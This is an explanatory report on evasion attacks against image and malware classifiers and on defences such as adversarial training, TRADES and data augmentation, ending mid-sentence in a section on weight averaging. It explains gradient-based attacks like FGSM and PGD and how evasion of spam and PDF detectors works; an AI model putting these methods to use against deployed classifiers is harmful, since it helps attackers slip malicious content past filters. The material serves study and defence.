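# Data augmentation and representation learning as defences against evasion attacks, and their cost in clean accuracy

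## What is an evasion attack, and how is robustness measured?

In an evasion attack, someone alters an input to a trained machine-learning model so that the model misclassifies it. The altered input is called an adversarial example. The alteration can be tiny. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) changed the pixels of photographs that an image classifier had recognised correctly, by amounts a viewer can hardly perceive, and the classifier then labelled them all as ostriches.

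Robustness is a model's ability to keep answering correctly under such attacks, and one way to get it is to change how the model learns. Data augmentation enlarges the training set with transformed, mixed or generated examples. Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to that set. Representation learning trains the model so that small changes to the input have less effect on the values computed in its inner layers. All of these can also change accuracy on ordinary inputs, often for the worse, and most of the research concerns how much robustness a model gains for a given loss of that accuracy. Two other families of defence are input purification, which cleans an input before the model classifies it, and certified defences, which come with a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the prediction.

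### Evasion, poisoning and random noise

In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) distinguish evasion from data poisoning by what the attacker can change. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the data the model learns from, for example by slipping mislabelled messages into a spam filter's training mail. In an evasion attack, the attacker can change only the inputs to the trained model, as when a spammer rewrites a message until it gets through the filter.

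Random corruption, such as sensor noise or blur, differs from both because nobody has chosen it with the model in mind. Szegedy and colleagues trained a small network on half the training images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and it misclassified 2% of the test images. Adversarial changes with an average size of 0.062, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 100%, while random noise of size 0.06 raised it only to 2.2%. A good score on noisy images is therefore very weak evidence that a model can resist an attacker.

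The word "evasion" comes from security, where an attacker tries to get past a filter. Biggio and Roli date the first attacks on learned spam filters to 2004, when researchers showed that a few edits to an email (misspelling words typical of spam, adding words typical of honest mail) would get it past a linear classifier and leave the message readable. People hoped for some years that non-linear models would hold up better, until *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published at a conference in 2013) gave a general method for attacking them: the attacker computes the gradient of the classifier's score, which gives the direction in which the score changes fastest, and moves the input in that direction while staying within a set distance of the original.

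In one experiment, an attacker tried to get malicious PDF files past detectors that counted keywords in a file's structure. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removal tends to corrupt the file. With the threshold set so that a detector wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless files, adding five to ten keywords almost always got a malicious file past a linear detector.

Szegedy's group found evasion attacks on images at about the same time. According to Biggio and Roli, the group wanted to see what networks had learned about objects, and found that tiny changes to an image could change a network's answer, though they had expected this to require visible changes to the object or its background. They called the altered images "adversarial examples", and the interest that followed shifted most of the research from spam and malware to images.

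### What the attacker may know and change

A claim of robustness is meaningful only under a stated threat model, which sets limits on what the attacker may know and change. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture, trained weights and any built-in defence. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the model's outputs.

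Keeping a model secret offers limited protection, because an attacker can train a substitute, attack that, and use the same inputs against the original. Biggio and colleagues found that evasion was only slightly less likely with substitutes trained on 100 files than with full knowledge of the model. Adversarial images also transfer between models. When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged their adversarial changes to size 0.1, images made for one network caused 43% error in another trained on entirely different digits, while random noise of that size caused 2.7%. Most work on defences therefore assumes a white-box attacker. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, add that capping the attacker's computing time does not solve the problem, because a model that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second if the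 attacks are equally successful.

The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the limit on the size of the change. For an image, δ (delta) is the list of changes to all the pixel values, and its size is commonly measured in two ways.

- The L-infinity size of δ is its largest single entry, so an L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value up or down by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps, about 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale.
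- The L2 size is the ordinary straight-line length, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), which lets the attacker trade a big change in one place against small changes elsewhere.

L-infinity and L2 budgets permit quite different attacks. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 3,072 values. Shifting all of them by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.74. An attacker limited to that L2 length could instead change three values from 0 to 1 (length √3, about 1.73) and leave the rest alone. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on L-infinity examples gives limited robustness under other distance measures, so a robustness figure is nearly useless without the attack budget used to measure it.

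Both measures only roughly approximate whether a person would notice the change. Real attackers often face other constraints, such as keeping a malicious file working, which is why the PDF study counted added keywords instead.

### How small changes add up

It seems odd that a change of 3% per pixel could matter so much. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an explanation that needs only a linear model. Such a model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, then picks one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The attacker nudges every input by ε in whichever direction lowers the score. Each nudge lowers it by ε times the size of that input's weight, and all of them pull the same way, so the total shift is

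ε × (average size of a weight) × (number of inputs).

For example, an image might have 3,072 values, each with a weight of size 0.01, and the attack a budget of 8/255 per value. Changing one value by the full budget moves the score by only about 0.0003. Changing them all to lower the score moves it by 0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. If the model started with a score of 0.9, which the logistic formula turns into 71% confidence in the right class, the score falls to about −0.06 and confidence to 48%, so the model picks the wrong class.

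The same arithmetic explains why random noise has so little effect. If each input is nudged up or down with equal probability, most of the nudges cancel, and the typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. In this example the typical shift is about 0.017, roughly 55 times smaller than the attacker's. The gap widens as images get larger.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the linear case on a model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original digits and 99% on digits attacked with a budget of 0.25. They then extended the idea to neural networks with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack that treats the network as linear near the image. Because the attack worked well, they attributed the vulnerability of deep networks to excessive linearity.

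That further claim is less certain. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that, in real networks, many separate linear pieces lie between an image and its adversarial example, with more in the direction of the FGSM attack than in random directions. So the sum above shows why a large number of inputs helps an attacker, and it is exact for linear models, but it does not fully explain what goes wrong in a deep network.

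### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a specified attack has tried to cause a misclassification by changing each input within a set budget. An input that the model misclassifies before the attack counts as an error in both measures, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

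Most of the numbers in this report come from MNIST and three other image collections. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, trucks and airplanes. Each image has 3,072 values, as in the example above. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 classes, which makes them harder to classify. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, usually in 1,000 classes, and each image has 150,528 values at the size networks normally use.

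A vanilla model, one trained without any defence, can have high clean accuracy but no robust accuracy. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report a standard CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 94.78%. Its robust accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 is 0%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

How fast accuracy falls depends on the budget and on the attack. In *Evasion Attacks*, a study meant for teaching, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained a small network on MNIST and attacked it with FGSM and projected gradient descent (PGD) at a range of budgets. PGD takes many small gradient steps and moves the image back inside the budget whenever a step takes it outside.

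| Accuracy at an L-infinity budget of | 0 (clean) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under FGSM | 98.63% | 95.03% | 84.62% | 60.20% | 27.89% | 1.72% |
| Under PGD | 98.63% | 93.90% | 75.14% | 32.47% | 6.02% | 0.41% |

A budget of 0.30 is very large for CIFAR-10. It is less extreme for MNIST, because nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper, and people can still read the digits after quite large changes. But the MNIST network kept 93.90% accuracy at a budget of 0.05, while the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell to zero at 0.031. This is a good reason not to apply conclusions from MNIST to harder images.

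In the 0.15 column, both rows use the same network, test images and budget, but a tester who ran only FGSM would have reported nearly twice the robust accuracy measured under PGD.

### Why defences need strong attacks

That gap comes from an attack that stops after one step. A worse problem arises when the defence interferes with the attack. Hummel and colleagues also tried a simple defence, rounding each pixel to one of 16 brightness levels before classification, and accuracy at 0.15 under PGD rose from 32.47% to 46.56%. But they had generated the adversarial examples against the network without rounding, so the attack did not target the defence.

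Attacking it takes some thought, because a rounded value stays constant and then jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and a gradient attack has nothing to follow. This is called gradient masking. The attack fails because it lacks a usable gradient, even though adversarial examples still exist. Biggio and colleagues had already encountered a similar problem in the PDF study. Neural networks looked much more robust than the other detectors, which they traced to flat regions where their gradient attack stalled. When they added a term to the attack that pulled each malicious file towards the legitimate ones, evasion became much more likely.

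Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, within the threat models set in the defences' own papers. For steps like rounding, they ran the defence normally to get the prediction, but replaced the step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For defences with random steps, they averaged the gradient over many draws.

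The corrections were large. One defence, which replaced each pixel value with a string of zeros and ones, had a reported robust accuracy of 50% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. The new attack reduced this to 0%. When the same encoding was combined with adversarial training, robust accuracy fell from a reported 80% to 30%, which is lower than the 47% that adversarial training kept without the encoding. Only two of the nine defences showed no sign of masking, and both were forms of adversarial training.

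There are warning signs. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- a one-step attack beats a many-step attack;
- a black-box attack beats a white-box attack;
- an attack with no limit on the change still fails on some inputs;
- random guessing within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed;
- a bigger budget does not bring more success.

The MNIST table shows none of the signs that could appear in it. Many researchers came to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that the five signs miss some cases, as Athalye and colleagues had warned they might.

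A better test is an adaptive attack, which is designed against a particular defence with full knowledge of how it works. By 2020 nearly all new defences were tested with one, but this did not help much. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and, without any new techniques, reduced the accuracy of each well below the published figure. Almost all thirteen had already been tested adaptively, but their designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without working out what would break their own. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than the failed ones, but no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences, so Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

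However, the standard test in the field is automated. AutoAttack runs a fixed set of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients, and counts an input as robust only if all four fail on it. This can give a lower robust accuracy than any single attack does. If two attacks each fool a model on 40 images out of 100 but share only 20 of them, together they fool it on 60, and robust accuracy is 40% rather than the 60% measured with either attack alone. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. A fixed test has the advantage of treating every model alike, which a collection of home-made attacks can't do. But the work on adaptive attacks implies that a defence with some unusual component may stop these four attacks and still fail against one built specifically for it. AutoAttack is therefore best read as a minimum standard, to be supplemented with an adaptive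 attack for anything other than an ordinary network with ordinary gradients.

Even then, robust accuracy measured by attack is only an upper bound on the true value. Salvatore and colleagues define robust accuracy strictly, as the share of test images for which no successful change exists within the budget. Testers can't search every possible change, so they count the images on which their attacks failed. Some of those images may have adversarial examples that a better attack would find, so further attacks on the same model can only lower the measured figure or leave it unchanged.

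## How does adversarial training work?

Adversarial training generates adversarial examples while a model is learning and trains the model to classify them correctly. It is still the standard defence. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports that every competitive model on the RobustBench leaderboard relies on it. This is partly because the leaderboard excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation each time they classify an input, since adaptive attacks often break such defences.

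### The min-max objective

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to minimise its average loss on the training examples. The loss measures how wrong a prediction is. Image classifiers usually use cross-entropy loss, which is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. This loss is 0.105 when p is 0.9, and 2.303 when p is 0.1.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each example with the worst loss an attacker could cause:

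min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ (theta) stands for the model's weights, x for an image, y for its correct class, and S for the set of changes δ that the threat model allows. The inner maximisation represents the attacker, who looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most while the weights stay fixed. The outer minimisation represents the defender, who looks for weights that keep even this worst loss small.

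If the worst-case loss on an image is small enough, no change in S can make the model misclassify it, however the attacker finds the change. Computing this inner maximum exactly is intractable for networks of useful size, so training uses an attack to approximate it. The attack may miss the worst change, so a small loss under that attack doesn't guarantee that the model will classify the image correctly under every change in S.

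Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD, the many-step attack described earlier, is a good stand-in for the worst-case attack. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different adversarial examples, but the losses for any one image were nearly the same. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but accepted that a few isolated examples with much higher loss might exist.

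### One training step

A common recipe for CIFAR-10 uses ten attack steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used these settings, as did Huang and colleagues two years later. For each batch of images, the basic procedure is:

1. Add a random amount between −8/255 and 8/255 to every pixel value.
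2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, and move each value by 2/255 in whichever direction raises the loss.
3. Bring any value that is now more than 8/255 from the original back to that limit. This is the projection.
4. Repeat the gradient step and the projection until there have been ten of each.
5. Compute the loss on the altered images, with their original labels, and adjust the weights to reduce it.

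Suppose a pixel value is 100 in the original image, on the 0-to-255 scale, and the attack may change it by at most 8, so it must stay between 92 and 108. The random start puts it at 97. If a higher value keeps raising the loss, it goes to 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107. The next step would take it to 109, but the projection returns it to 108, where it stays unless the gradient changes sign. Ten steps of 2 total 20, which is more than the range's width of 16, so the attack can reach either limit from any starting point.

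The weight update treats the altered image as fixed, although new weights would also change which alteration is worst. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, which implies that, for a smooth loss, a step that reduces the loss at the worst-case input also reduces the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because common networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. In practice, the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training, which supports the method.

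### Augmentation aimed at the current model

Adversarial training is a form of data augmentation, since it adds altered images to the training data under their original labels. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the usual augmentations, such as shifting a photograph sideways, produce images that might well appear in the test set, while an adversarial example is very unlikely to occur naturally and is useful because it exposes a flaw in the model.

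Unlike shifted images, adversarial examples also depend on the model's weights. A programmer could prepare shifted images before training begins, but adversarial examples become outdated as the model changes, so the training program has to make new ones at every step. If it goes through the training set 100 times (100 epochs), it makes 100 adversarial examples from each photograph, each against a different version of the model.

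The method works because of this targeting. On MNIST, FGSM with a budget of 0.25 fooled Goodfellow's undefended network on 89.4% of test images, and adversarial training cut this to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same maximum size barely helped, because random changes seldom give the model a hard example to learn from. Error was 86.2% when the noise moved every pixel by the full budget and 90.4% when it moved each by a random amount within it.

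### From one attack step to many

The 2014 version of adversarial training used a single FGSM step and gave equal weight to the losses on clean and adversarial images. It slightly improved clean accuracy, reducing the network's error on unmodified digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. Adversarial examples made for the undefended network fooled the defended one 19.6% of the time, slightly more often than examples made for the defended network itself. Athalye and colleagues later listed this pattern, in which a black-box attack beats a white-box attack, as a warning sign of gradient masking.

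The failure was much clearer on ImageNet. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained a network on one-step adversarial examples that pushed each image towards the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. At a budget of 8/255, this raised accuracy under the one-step attack from 27.2% to 74.5% and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. But when they ran the same attack in many small steps, accuracy was only 3.0%, barely above the 1.8% of an undefended network.

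Kurakin and colleagues also found that networks trained on FGSM examples could classify FGSM images more accurately than clean ones. FGSM uses the correct label to work out which way to change each pixel. They believe the resulting pattern is so regular that the network learns to infer the label from it. They called this effect "label leaking". It disappeared with many-step attacks, whose results are less predictable.

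Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on many-step examples, without success, and suggested that it might require much larger models. Mądry and colleagues succeeded, partly because they used larger networks. Their smallest networks gave the same answer for every image when trained against PGD, though ordinary training made them accurate. Robustness requires a more complicated boundary between classes, which a larger network can represent.

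For CIFAR-10 they used a wide network and seven attack steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.

| Test on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy of Mądry's network |
|---|---|
| Clean images | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

With ordinary training, the wide network reached 95.2% on clean images. The defence lowered clean accuracy by about eight points and raised robust accuracy from roughly zero to 45.8%. The drop in clean accuracy was much smaller on MNIST, where the defended network scored 98.8% on clean digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack at a budget of 0.3.

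Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result far from satisfactory, but it held up when Athalye and colleagues attacked it.

### The cost of a training step

Each attack step requires a forward pass through the network to get the loss and a backward pass to get the gradient. Bartoldson and colleagues count a training iteration with a ten-step attack as taking nine times as much computation as a regular one. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) ran Mądry's published CIFAR-10 code on their own hardware and put the full training time at 4,966 minutes, or about 83 hours.

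One attempt to save time, "free" adversarial training, repeats the same batch several times and uses each gradient computation to update both the images and the weights. Training this way took 674 minutes. Wong and colleagues went back to FGSM, which only doubles the computation per epoch, and added a random start. Their CIFAR-10 model reached 45% robust accuracy in about six minutes, and they concluded that one-step training could be as effective as PGD training.

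That conclusion is slightly overstated. Much of the speed came from a better schedule for the size of the weight updates and from lower-precision arithmetic, both of which also work with PGD. With both, training with seven-step PGD reached 45% robust accuracy in about 17 minutes. One-step training still takes less compute, but its best model reached 46.06%, compared with 50.69% for PGD when trained for longer.

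### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training is also fragile. Wong and colleagues varied the training attack's starting point and step size, kept its budget at 8/255, and tested each model with 50-step PGD.

| Start of the attack | Step size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
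| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Adversarial training with FGSM can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which the model becomes moderately robust early in training and then suddenly loses all its robustness. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded one such collapse around epoch 23, when accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Anyone who tested the model only with FGSM, the attack used in training, would have thought it had become much more robust.

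Andriushchenko and Flammarion's explanation is that FGSM finds the worst change only if the loss is close to linear within the budget, so that the gradient is nearly the same throughout. They compared the direction of the gradient at an image with its direction at a random point nearby, and the agreement between the two collapsed at the same time as the robustness. Once the loss surface bends sharply, FGSM picks harmless changes, and the model gets a low training loss without ever training on the dangerous ones. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore added a penalty, GradAlign, for gradients that point in different directions, and it prevented the collapse in their experiments.

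Researchers disagree about why the random start helps. Wong and colleagues thought it gave the model a wider variety of examples. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD but forcing every pixel change to the full budget, up or down, which removes most of the variety. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for normal PGD training, so variety doesn't seem to matter much. They argue that a random start helps by making the average change smaller, which keeps it in the region where the linear approximation is still good. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness did nearly as well as the random-start version (45.35% against 45.60%, with training stopped before any collapse).

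*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) gives a different account, in which what matters is whether the model can recover from a collapse. The study removed the random start and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the model collapsed. The model recovered each time and ended up robust.

A random start does not reliably prevent the collapse, whichever account of it is right. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was back at zero by 10/255. Wong and colleagues guard against the collapse by running a short PGD attack on one batch after each epoch and stopping training if accuracy suddenly drops. Many-step training has a slower problem, robust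 overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images declines late in training.

### TRADES and the choice between two accuracies

Mądry's objective contains no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, provided one. They start by splitting the errors a model makes under attack:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

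Natural error is the share of inputs that the model misclassifies without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that an allowed change can push across the decision boundary into another class. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network has a natural error of 12.7% and a robust error of at least 54.2%, so its boundary error is at least 41.5%. Most of its failures under attack are therefore on images that it would otherwise classify correctly.

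Training can't minimise these shares directly, because a count of errors has no useful gradient. Zhang and colleagues replaced each with a smooth loss, and named the resulting method TRADES:

loss = L(f(x), y) + β × max over x′ within the budget of L(f(x), f(x′))

Here f(x) is the list of probabilities the model gives for the clean image, and f(x′) is the list for the altered one. The first term rewards accuracy on clean images. The second penalises any difference between the two predictions, whether or not they are correct, which pushes the decision boundary away from the training images. The weight β (beta) sets the balance between the two terms. Zhang and colleagues write it as 1/λ, but later papers use β.

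PGD now looks for the altered image whose prediction differs most from the prediction for the clean image. It starts from a tiny random change because the two predictions are identical at the clean image, so the gradient there is zero.

Zhang and colleagues' formula uses cross-entropy to measure the difference between predictions. Implementations generally use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the same cross-entropy minus the entropy of the clean prediction. The divergence is zero when the predictions match.

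For example, a two-class model might give the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the altered one, with β set to 5.

- The accuracy term is −ln(0.9) = 0.105.
- The difference between the predictions is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.226.
- The total loss is 0.105 + 5 × 0.226, or about 1.24.

The model classifies both images correctly, but its drop in confidence greatly increases its loss. A model that assigns the correct class a probability of 0.6 on both images has a higher accuracy term, but its predictions do not differ, so its total loss is only that term, 0.511. With β at 5, training favours this second model, which is less confident but more consistent. With β at 1, the first model's loss is only 0.33, so training favours it instead.

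Zhang and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 network with a range of weights and tested it with 20-step PGD at a budget of 0.031, about 8/255.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As β rises, each point of clean accuracy lost brings a smaller gain in robust accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by about 18. Going from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raises robust accuracy by only 6. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 reduces clean accuracy by just a quarter of a point and raises robust accuracy by 4.6 points, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the task being easier.

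TRADES also improved on Mądry's method in a direct comparison. On a larger network with β at 1, TRADES reached 88.64% clean accuracy and 49.14% robust accuracy, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for Mądry's model. With β at 6, TRADES reached 84.92% clean and 56.61% robust accuracy. A 1,000-step attack reduced that robust accuracy only to 56.43%, although a different attack would be a stronger test than more steps of the same one. Bartoldson et al. and Huang et al. both still train with the TRADES loss.

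### Attacks outside the training budget

Mądry and colleagues hoped that training against PGD would protect a model from any attack that uses gradients to search for a change within S, the set of allowed changes. The training objective does not constrain the model's behaviour outside that set.

Adversarial training usually also protects against attacks with a smaller budget than the one used in training, since any change within 4/255 is also within 8/255. Mądry's networks did at least as well below the training budget as at it. One-step training is less dependable, even against smaller budgets. Kurakin and colleagues found that training with a fixed budget made a network robust only at that exact budget, so they drew a random one for each image, up to 16/255. Both kinds of training protect less well against larger budgets. The accuracy of Mądry's MNIST network dropped sharply soon after the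 attack budget passed the 0.3 used in training.

Evidence is mixed on whether this robustness extends to other distance measures. The same MNIST network, trained only on L-infinity examples, stayed fairly accurate under PGD with an L2 budget of 4.5. Moving all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.3 gives an L2 length of 8.4, so the network had trained on changes that were larger overall, though more evenly spread. Athalye and colleagues' warning about other distance measures still holds, because an L2 attacker may concentrate the change on a few pixels, and a CIFAR-10 model trained with a limit of 8/255 per value is not trained on such changes.

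Rotations and distortions fall further outside the set of changes used in training. Turning a photograph by a few degrees moves every edge in it, and pixels near an edge can change by far more than 8/255 even though the picture looks much the same. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) cites several studies that found PGD training protects mainly against the types of attack used in training. A defender can add rotations or L2 changes to S, since the min-max objective works with any set of changes that an attack can search. But each addition requires another attack during training, which further increases the computation, and the defender has to anticipate each type of change before an attacker uses it.

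## Does ordinary data augmentation make a model harder to evade?

Ordinary data augmentation alone gives a model very little protection against evasion attacks, because its transformations are random rather than chosen to fool the model, as adversarial examples are. Adding it to adversarial training can raise robust accuracy by a few points, and usually raises clean accuracy too if the network is large enough.

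### The common transformations

The standard recipe for CIFAR-10 flips each training image left to right half the time, pads every side with four blank pixels, and crops a random 32-by-32 square from the result. Adversarial training normally applies the same flips and crops before attacking the image. Other transformations change more of the image.

- Cutout blanks out a random square.
- Mixup blends two images and their labels in the same proportion. A blend of 70% cat and 30% truck gets the label 0.7 cat, 0.3 truck.
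- CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels by area. A 16-by-16 patch covers a quarter of a CIFAR-10 image, so a cat with a patch of truck gets the label 0.75 cat, 0.25 truck.
- AutoAugment applies combinations of rotations, colour changes and similar operations, which a search algorithm selected because they improved ordinary accuracy. RandAugment picks such operations at random and needs far less searching.
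- AugMix puts an image through several random chains of operations and blends the results.

### Augmentation without adversarial training

Several papers had credited mixup and CutMix with making models more robust, but their experiments also used flips, crops or other classical transformations. To separate the effects, Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, trained ResNet-18 networks, a fairly small standard design, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with each newer method alone, then combined with a classical mix of flips, rotations and colour changes. They also varied the probability of altering a training image from 10% to 100%.

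| Training images altered by | Clean accuracy, compared with no augmentation | Robust accuracy, compared with no augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup | Slightly lower | Much lower |
| CutMix | Much higher | Much lower |
| Cutout | Slightly higher | Slightly lower |
| Classical mix | Much higher | Much higher |
| Classical mix and mixup | Much higher | Slightly higher |
| Classical mix and CutMix | Much higher | Slightly higher |
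| Classical mix and Cutout | Much higher | Much higher |

The classical transformations produced the gains in robustness, and adding mixup or CutMix to them reduced those gains. When mixup or CutMix was used alone, robustness fell further as more images were altered.

However, these results come from a very limited attack. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues used PGD with an L-infinity budget of 1/255, an eighth of the usual 8/255, because it was just large enough to show differences between the models. At 8/255, a network without adversarial training can score 0%, as the earlier CIFAR-10 example showed.

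To find out why, they also measured how often each model's prediction changed at random points a small, fixed distance from a test image. The models whose predictions changed most often were also the easiest to attack, which suggests that mixup and CutMix leave a more irregular boundary between classes. This is a correlation across models, so it doesn't prove that the irregular boundary makes them easier to attack.

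### Random corruption is a different problem

Augmentation has a better reputation for robustness than these results suggest, partly because people also use "robustness" to mean resistance to blur and noise. In *The Power of Many*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of robustness on the same CIFAR-10 networks, trained without adversarial examples.

| Augmentation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Accuracy under PGD |
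|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla model | 91.13% | 44.01% | 0.43% |
| CutMix | 90.55% | 43.41% | 4.89% |
| Mixup | 90.85% | 51.67% | 6.22% |
| RandAugment | 92.60% | 54.40% | 3.72% |
| AutoAugment | 92.10% | 55.95% | 2.42% |
| AugMix | 92.02% | 67.14% | 4.75% |

AugMix raises accuracy by 23 points on corrupted images but by only about four under attack. It is worth considering for problems such as a dirty camera lens, but it would do little to stop an attacker.

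A weak attack can make an augmented model look more robust than it is. Under one-step FGSM, the mixup network's accuracy was 21.43%, more than three times its accuracy under PGD. Much of the FGSM accuracy seems to come from mixup's blended labels, which discourage fully confident predictions. When Wang's group removed the blended labels, accuracy under FGSM fell to 3.91%, slightly below the vanilla model's 4.60%. Training RandAugment with similarly softened labels raised its accuracy under FGSM from 6.37% to 43.48%, but its accuracy under PGD was only 22.11%, and a stronger attack might reduce that further.

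Wang and colleagues also propose their own method. They train a separate network in advance to produce harmful changes, freeze it, and use it as one more transformation. Combined with AugMix and random erasing, the method reached 92.29% clean accuracy and 48.83% accuracy under PGD, which would be remarkable for a method that barely reduces clean accuracy.

There are good reasons to doubt the 48.83% score. The evaluation did not include AutoAttack, and the adversarially trained model used for comparison scored 68.00% under PGD but only 48.95% under FGSM. FGSM takes one step and PGD takes many, so FGSM should not be the more effective attack. Athalye and colleagues list this pattern as a warning sign. Weak testing makes a model look more robust than it is, so the low scores in the table are still informative, but the 48.83% needs a stronger test.

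### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training seems like an obvious place to use more augmentation, because it suffers badly from robust overfitting. Late in training, robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on test images. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, this reduces robustness without eliminating it.

In a typical case from *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, Li and Spratling (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs against ten-step PGD, with flips and crops. At its best point, the network had 82.50% clean accuracy and 48.21% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. By the end of training, clean accuracy had risen to 83.99% but robust accuracy had fallen to 42.46%, a loss that would have been missed by tracking clean accuracy alone.

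Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, proposed early stopping as a simple remedy. They measured robust accuracy on held-out images during training and kept the version of the model that scored highest. This did about as well as the more elaborate methods of the time, and improved plain adversarial training about as much as TRADES did.

They also tried Cutout and mixup. Both slowed the decline in robust accuracy, but neither gave a meaningfully higher peak than early stopping with ordinary crops. Two other groups reached the same conclusion that year, and for a while researchers generally accepted that augmentation beyond flips and crops was useless in adversarial training.

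Flips and crops themselves, however, substantially improve both clean and robust accuracy. Addepalli, Jain and Babu, in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022), trained a ResNet-18 with no augmentation and then with flips and crops. Adding flips and crops raised clean accuracy from 76.32% to 82.41% and robust accuracy from 43.20% to 50.00%. None of the more complicated transformations in this section adds as much robustness on CIFAR-10.

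### Why CutMix needs weight averaging

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021), found a way to make the newer transformations useful. Alongside the network in training, they kept a second set of weights, updated at every step:

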